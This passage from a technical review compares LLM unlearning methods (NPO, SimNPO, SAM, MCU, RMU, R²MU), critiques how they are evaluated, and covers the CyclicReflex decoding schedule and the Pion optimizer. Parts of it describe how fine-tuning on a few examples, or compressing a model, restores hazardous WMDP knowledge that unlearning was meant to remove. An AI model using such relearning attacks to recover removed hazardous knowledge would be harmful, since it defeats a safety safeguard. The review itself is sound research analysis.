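Xiao and colleagues traced the weakness to the model's internal features. Unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which these features vary most, and relearning restores those directions first. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes these main directions from the forget loss so that the forgetting happens in the other directions. They compared MCU with SAM by adding each to their strongest base method, which disrupts internal features and filters the gradients. Lower accuracy after the attack is better. MCU did better on biology (26.4% against 31.4% for SAM) and on the dates of historical events (30.9% against 36.9%),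 while SAM did better on cybersecurity (28.5% against 31.6% for MCU).

They conclude that SAM's benefit is inconsistent and MCU's is more reliable, but their full results support the first claim better than the second. They tested each technique with four base methods on three datasets, and each had the lower accuracy after the attack in six of the twelve comparisons. In four of the six where SAM's accuracy was lower, general knowledge was lower too. Two of the SAM rows, for different datasets, are identical in all five figures, so at least one is probably a copying error.

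MCU does perform better when measured by how much accuracy rises during the attack, but Xiao and colleagues call that measure hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies. The base method seems to matter more than either addition. On biology, accuracy with SAM ended about 30 points lower when it was combined with their strongest base method than with NPO.

The results in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) look worse for Fan's methods. The researchers unlearned 10% of TOFU's authors from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, retrained it on 20 forgotten examples, and measured how much its answers to other forgotten questions overlapped with the correct ones. The overlap was 0.35 for NPO, 0.41 for NPO with SAM and 0.46 for SimNPO. Seven strengthened versions of NPO, including SAM, averaged 0.41, so the defences seem to have made relearning easier.

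That comparison is unfair to SAM, though, because the SAM model had forgotten much less before the attack. It scored 0.76 on a combined measure of remaining forget-set knowledge, against 0.30 for NPO, and its utility was twice as high, at 0.60. The final scores therefore can't isolate SAM's effect. The same applies to SimNPO, which started at 0.53 with a utility of 0.59.

Yin and colleagues' results on forget quality challenge the SimNPO paper more directly. None of the 14 methods they tested passed TOFU's forget-quality test, and the best p-value was about 0.001. In its own paper, SimNPO had reached a p-value of 0.45 on the same 10% task with Llama-2-7B, a larger and older model. The change of model or the choice of settings could explain the difference, but SimNPO's near-match with retraining doesn't always carry over.

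Yin and colleagues argue that losses like NPO's stop suppressing an answer once it becomes unlikely, which leaves the correct word's score too close to that of the highest-scoring alternative. Their method, which keeps suppressing the answer, cut the average overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18 but also reduced average utility from 0.27 to 0.11.

### What multiple-choice scores miss

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, re-examined the field's measures, including those behind Fan's earlier results. Fan and Changsheng Wang share first authorship of the current version, which is due to appear at the WSDM conference in February 2027. It sorts twelve methods into three families:

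- *Divergence-driven* methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. NPO, SimNPO and NPO with SAM belong here.
- *Representation misalignment* disrupts the model's internal features, as RMU does.
- *Rejection-based* methods train the model to refuse or to say that it doesn't know.

The authors applied all twelve to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the WMDP biology questions. They mainly criticize the use of multiple-choice accuracy. In one example, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU chose the same wrong option, so a multiple-choice test would score them the same. When the answer was open-ended, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote an irrelevant sentence. NPO had lowered the scores of all four options to a similar level, so the NPO model's wrong choice reflected general damage to its output rather than the loss of one fact.

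Open questions are a better test. The share of free-text responses containing the correct answer fell from 70% to 16% with RMU, 2% with NPO, and 0% with both SimNPO and NPO with SAM. But open questions are not sufficient on their own, because a model that writes nonsense would also score 0%, so the authors also tested how well the models followed instructions and solved maths problems. Divergence-driven methods such as NPO did substantially worse than RMU on these tests, although their multiple-choice scores for general knowledge were comparable. RMU had the best overall balance, and SimNPO was the best of the divergence-driven methods.

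TOFU and MUSE require researchers to first train a model on the material it will later forget, and Fan and colleagues found that this training already makes the model much worse at following instructions. TOFU's scores can also miss remaining knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models whose scores suggest near-complete forgetting while their answers merely rephrase the sensitive information. It attributes this to NPO-type methods, which shift probability from the original wording to similar wordings.

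Robustness depends on the benchmark too. Compressing a model to 4 bits per weight raised NPO's score for forgotten knowledge on MUSE Books from 2.10 to 30.30, but left its WMDP accuracy unchanged at 28%. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that simpler optimizers, such as those that use only the signs of the gradients, can also make forgetting harder to undo by relearning or compression.

The WMDP figures in the SimNPO and SAM papers all come from multiple-choice questions, so they probably understate the damage to the models. They may also overstate the methods' robustness. Fan and colleagues suggest that divergence-driven methods resist adversarial prompts partly because the models have become worse at generating text, and this could also partly explain their resistance to relearning. SAM kept its advantage over plain NPO in the new tests, whether the attacker trained on forget-set data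 or unrelated data.

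## Reasoning models and training optimizers

The language models in those tests answer directly. A reasoning model first writes a *reasoning trace*, the text in which it works towards an answer.

### Forgetting in the reasoning trace

RMU, which scrambles a model's internal features, can leave hazardous information in a reasoning model's traces even when it suppresses correct final answers. Wang and colleagues, with Fan as co-first author, applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model with about eight billion weights. Accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions fell from 62% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but 20% of the traces still revealed some of the hazardous information. In one example, the model no longer gave the correct answer, B, but its trace still suggested that B was likely.

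Another language model judged the traces and counted a leak if a trace added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the correct answer. Two simple fixes barely helped. Starting each response with an empty trace left 19% of traces leaking, and training the model to avoid words such as "wait" left 20%.

Their own method, R²MU, also scrambles the model's features for the traces:

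1. Split each text in the forget set into segments and put the marker that opens a reasoning trace before each one, so that the model writes a trace about it.
2. Train the model to turn its internal features for those traces into random ones, as RMU already does for the text itself.
3. Meanwhile, keep its features for a set of maths reasoning traces close to those of the original model.

The full objective is

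$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert M_\theta(r_i) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(r) - M_{\theta_o}(r)\rVert^2.$$

Here $M_\theta$ stands for the model's internal features and $M_{\theta_o}$ for the original model's. The $r_i$ are the traces for the $N$ segments of a forget-set text, $r$ is a maths trace, and $u$ is a random vector scaled by $c$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance forgetting against reasoning ability.

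The table shows results for two model sizes. The reasoning score averages two maths tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Model and method | Leaking traces (%) | Hazardous questions correct (%) | Reasoning (%) | General knowledge (MMLU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.49 | 61.82 | 52.74 | 53.00 |
| 8B, RMU | 19.71 | 30.71 | 49.47 | 46.00 |
| 8B, R²MU without maths traces | 1.02 | 32.44 | 0.00 | 45.55 |
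| 8B, R²MU | 1.02 | 30.87 | 52.63 | 46.36 |
| 14B, original | 86.46 | 75.73 | 65.71 | 73.35 |
| 14B, RMU | 31.18 | 30.64 | 48.88 | 68.22 |
| 14B, R²MU without maths traces | 0.79 | 31.04 | 16.86 | 68.23 |
| 14B, R²MU | 0.00 | 30.71 | 63.00 | 68.44 |

R²MU nearly eliminated the leaks, but without the maths traces it also destroyed the smaller model's ability to reason. With the traces, the model kept its reasoning ability beyond maths too, scoring 38.9% on the science questions before unlearning and 40.4% after. Even then, general knowledge scores fell by 5 to 7 points, about as much as with RMU.

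Wang and colleagues also used R²MU to make the models safer, with a forget set from STAR-1, a collection of safety prompts and reasoning traces. Across three sets of harmful requests, R²MU raised the smaller model's share of safe responses from 51.7% to 84.0%, while RMU raised it to 63.6%.

The paper doesn't test R²MU against adversarial prompts or further training, as its authors acknowledge. This is a serious gap because a small amount of relearning undid NPO on the same benchmark. The leak score also counts irrelevant text as a success, so it doesn't distinguish forgetting from nonsense, a problem it shares with the open questions on WMDP. *REDaCT* (2026), a later paper on unlearning in reasoning models, also aims to remove information from both traces and answers.

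### Scheduling second thoughts

Words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" often mark the point where a reasoning model reconsiders. Discouraging them did little to stop leaks, but their frequency affects accuracy. According to *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model that rarely reconsiders may settle on a wrong answer too early, while one that reconsiders constantly may come close to the right answer and then move on.

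An existing method, TIP, makes reflection words less likely by a fixed amount early in the response. Fan and colleagues tested it with a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. It helped on problems where the model normally wrote long responses with many reflection words, but lowered accuracy on the rest. On one problem about circular seating, the model normally used 32 reflection words and answered correctly, but with TIP it used 11 and got the answer wrong.

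CyclicReflex alternates between encouraging and discouraging the words. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. CyclicReflex adds this amount to the scores of reflection words:

$$\delta(t) = A\left|\,4\cdot\frac{(t - C/4)\bmod C}{C} - 2\,\right| - A.$$

Here $t$ is the position in the response, $A$ is the largest change and $C$ is the length of a cycle in tokens. With $A = 5$ and $C = 600$, the change rises from 0 to 5 at token 150, falls to −5 at token 450 and returns to 0 at token 600. At a sampling temperature of 1, adding 5 to the score of "wait" alone would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 13%, and subtracting 5 would lower it to almost zero.

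The idea comes from *cyclical learning rates*. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each training step. If it is too low, training can get stuck at a poor solution, and if it is too high, training can overshoot a good one. A cyclical schedule alternates between large steps to explore and small steps to settle on a solution, and CyclicReflex treats reconsidering like a large step.

The analogy explains the shape of the schedule, but it isn't evidence that the schedule works. Results about learning rates concern numerical optimization, and the paper acknowledges that a theory for reasoning is still missing. The schedule also depends only on the position in the response, not on what the model is writing, so a hard problem is treated differently only because its longer response goes through more cycles.

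The table shows accuracy in percent without and with CyclicReflex. AIME and AMC are US maths competitions.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 74 → 77 | 23 → 30 | 19 → 23 | 63 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86 → 89 | 43 → 50 | 31 → 37 | 81 → 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83 → 85 | 42 → 53 | 30 → 37 | 81 → 90 |
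| Qwen3-4B | 60 → 68 | 13 → 23 | 3 → 10 | 47 → 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 86 | 37 → 43 | 27 → 33 | 79 → 84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88 → 90 | 43 → 50 | 33 → 40 | 83 → 88 |

Accuracy rose in every case, and the first three models' responses stayed about the same length. The Qwen3 models also gained 3 to 4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

Some of these gains are probably inflated. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a rise from 43% to 50% means two more correct answers. $A$ and $C$ were also tuned for these benchmarks, and the paper's description of the search doesn't mention a separate set of problems for tuning. Picking the best of many settings on the test problems would produce some gain even if the schedule were useless.

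Fan and coauthors also tuned TIP, which makes the comparison fairer. CyclicReflex beat it by 2 points on MATH500 with each of the three DeepSeek models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they also tried a simpler schedule that gradually shifts from encouraging reflection words to discouraging them. It scored 87% on MATH500 and 45% on AIME 2024, compared with 89% and 50% for CyclicReflex. The cycle seems to help, but probably by less than the differences in the table.

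Training a model to reconsider less can also save computation and improve accuracy. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu et al., 2026) reports that this shortened a 1.5-billion-weight model's responses by 53.1% and raised its accuracy by 5.8%. CyclicReflex is attractive mainly because it needs no training. *EPiC* (2025) reports that condensing the reasoning traces in the training data to 50% makes training about 1.5 times faster.

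### Muon and Pion

AdamW, long the standard optimizer, adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole matrices, the grids of numbers that hold most of a model's weights. The update to a matrix is also a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are called its *singular values*. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the update mostly changes the weights in a few directions.

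Muon pushes every singular value of the update towards 1, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. This works well in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Pion* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the project page for their own optimizer, attributes that success to a clean training signal spread over many directions.

Fan and colleagues argue that two other kinds of training lack such a signal. The part of a robot-control model that chooses movements produces only seven numbers at a time, so its gradients are concentrated in a few directions. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model receives one reward for a whole response, which makes the gradients noisy. In both cases, the strongest patterns carry most of the information, and Muon amplifies the weaker ones, which are mostly noise, until they are just as strong.

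Their optimizer, Pion, keeps the large singular values near 1 and pushes the small ones towards 0. (Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pion*, introduced an unrelated optimizer of the same name in the same month. It keeps the singular values of the model's weights fixed throughout training.)

Calculating singular values directly would be slow, so Muon reshapes them indirectly. It first scales the matrix $X$ so that the squares of its singular values add up to 1. Then it replaces $X$ five times with $aX + bXX^\top X + cX(X^\top X)^2$, which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to

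$$f(\sigma) = a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$$

and leaves the patterns themselves alone. Pion changes only $a$, $b$ and $c$, so a step costs the same as with Muon. Its *suppression* polynomial is

$$f_s(\sigma) = 2.5\sigma^3 - 1.5\sigma^5.$$

One step takes a singular value of 0.9 to $2.5 \times 0.729 - 1.5 \times 0.590 \approx 0.94$, and one of 0.3 to $2.5 \times 0.027 - 1.5 \times 0.0024 \approx 0.06$. A second step takes them to about 0.97 and 0.0006. The polynomial leaves a value of about 0.82 unchanged, raises values between that and 1, and lowers positive values below it.

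Because the squares add up to 1, at most one singular value can exceed the dividing line of 0.82. Pion can therefore begin with *promotion* steps, which use $1.875\sigma - 1.25\sigma^3 + 0.375\sigma^5$ to raise all the values while keeping their order. It uses at most two of its five steps for promotion. By these formulas, two promotion steps lower the dividing line to about 0.30, and at most eleven singular values in a matrix can exceed that. Pion is therefore a very selective filter, and the paper predicts that it will do worse than Muon in pretraining, where the weaker directions are useful.

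### Robot control

The main robot test used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up an object and putting it in a basket. After 1,500 training steps on the LIBERO Object tasks, a small robot-control model succeeded 100% of the time when trained with Pion, 97.0% with Muon and 32.2% with AdamW.

The large gap to AdamW says little about Pion, because the "Pion" model used Pion only for the part that chooses movements and Muon for the parts that process images and language. Fan and colleagues also varied the optimizer for each part on the same tasks:

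| Vision | Language | Action | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | AdamW | 43.6 |
| AdamW | AdamW | Muon | 40.0 |
| AdamW | AdamW | Pion | 73.6 |
| Muon | AdamW | AdamW | 96.8 |
| Pion | AdamW | AdamW | 17.8 |
| Muon | Muon | Muon | 97.0 |
| Muon | Muon | Pion | 100.0 |

Using Muon for vision alone raised the success rate to 96.8%. Pion helped the action part, most clearly when AdamW trained the rest, but it did badly on vision, as the paper's theory predicts. However, AdamW's score for what appears to be the same set-up is 32.2% in one table and 43.6% in another, so a lead of 3 points over Muon is weak evidence.

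A test on a real robot arm gives stronger support. Using a larger model trained on 200 human demonstrations, the robot attempted three tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate, 30 times each. It succeeded in 77 of 90 attempts with Pion, 35 with Muon and 28 with AdamW. The vision and language parts of the Pion model were again trained with Muon, so this time the gap between 77 and 35 comes from using Pion for the action part.

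### Reinforcement learning

Fan and colleagues compared the optimizers Muon, Pion and AdamW using two reinforcement learning algorithms, two sets of maths problems and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. In all eight combinations, accuracy collapsed to near zero with Muon, while models trained with Pion learned faster and reached higher accuracy than those trained with AdamW.

These runs used a version of Pion that filters each attention head separately. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that decide which earlier tokens to draw on, and pretraining leaves them with weights of different sizes. In the one setting where both versions were tested, ordinary Pion did worse than AdamW. Splitting by head wasn't enough to make Muon work, so filtering seems necessary but not sufficient. The model learned nothing with a reverse filter, which keeps the small singular values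 and suppresses the large ones.

The runs lasted only 40 or 80 training steps, and all three optimizers used the same learning rate. Optimizers often need different rates, so Muon might have done better with a rate chosen for it.

The closest outside evidence found shows that Muon can work in reinforcement learning, though it doesn't test Pion. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights on simulated household tasks that take many steps. Muon remained stable even when its updates were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. With one training algorithm, it raised the smallest model's success rate late in training from 29.0% to 54.6%. That advantage disappeared when they reduced Muon's updates to the size of AdamW's. In one test on the largest model, tuning AdamW nearly closed the gap in learning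 speed.

The tasks, models and training settings differ from Fan's, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that the collapse depends on the set-up, and that a fair test of Pion would tune the learning rate separately for each optimizer.

The best way to treat small singular values may also change during training. *DynMuon* raises each singular value to a power instead of setting them all to 1. It reports that positive powers help early in training and slightly negative powers help later. Positive powers favour the strong directions, as Pion does, while negative powers favour the weak ones.
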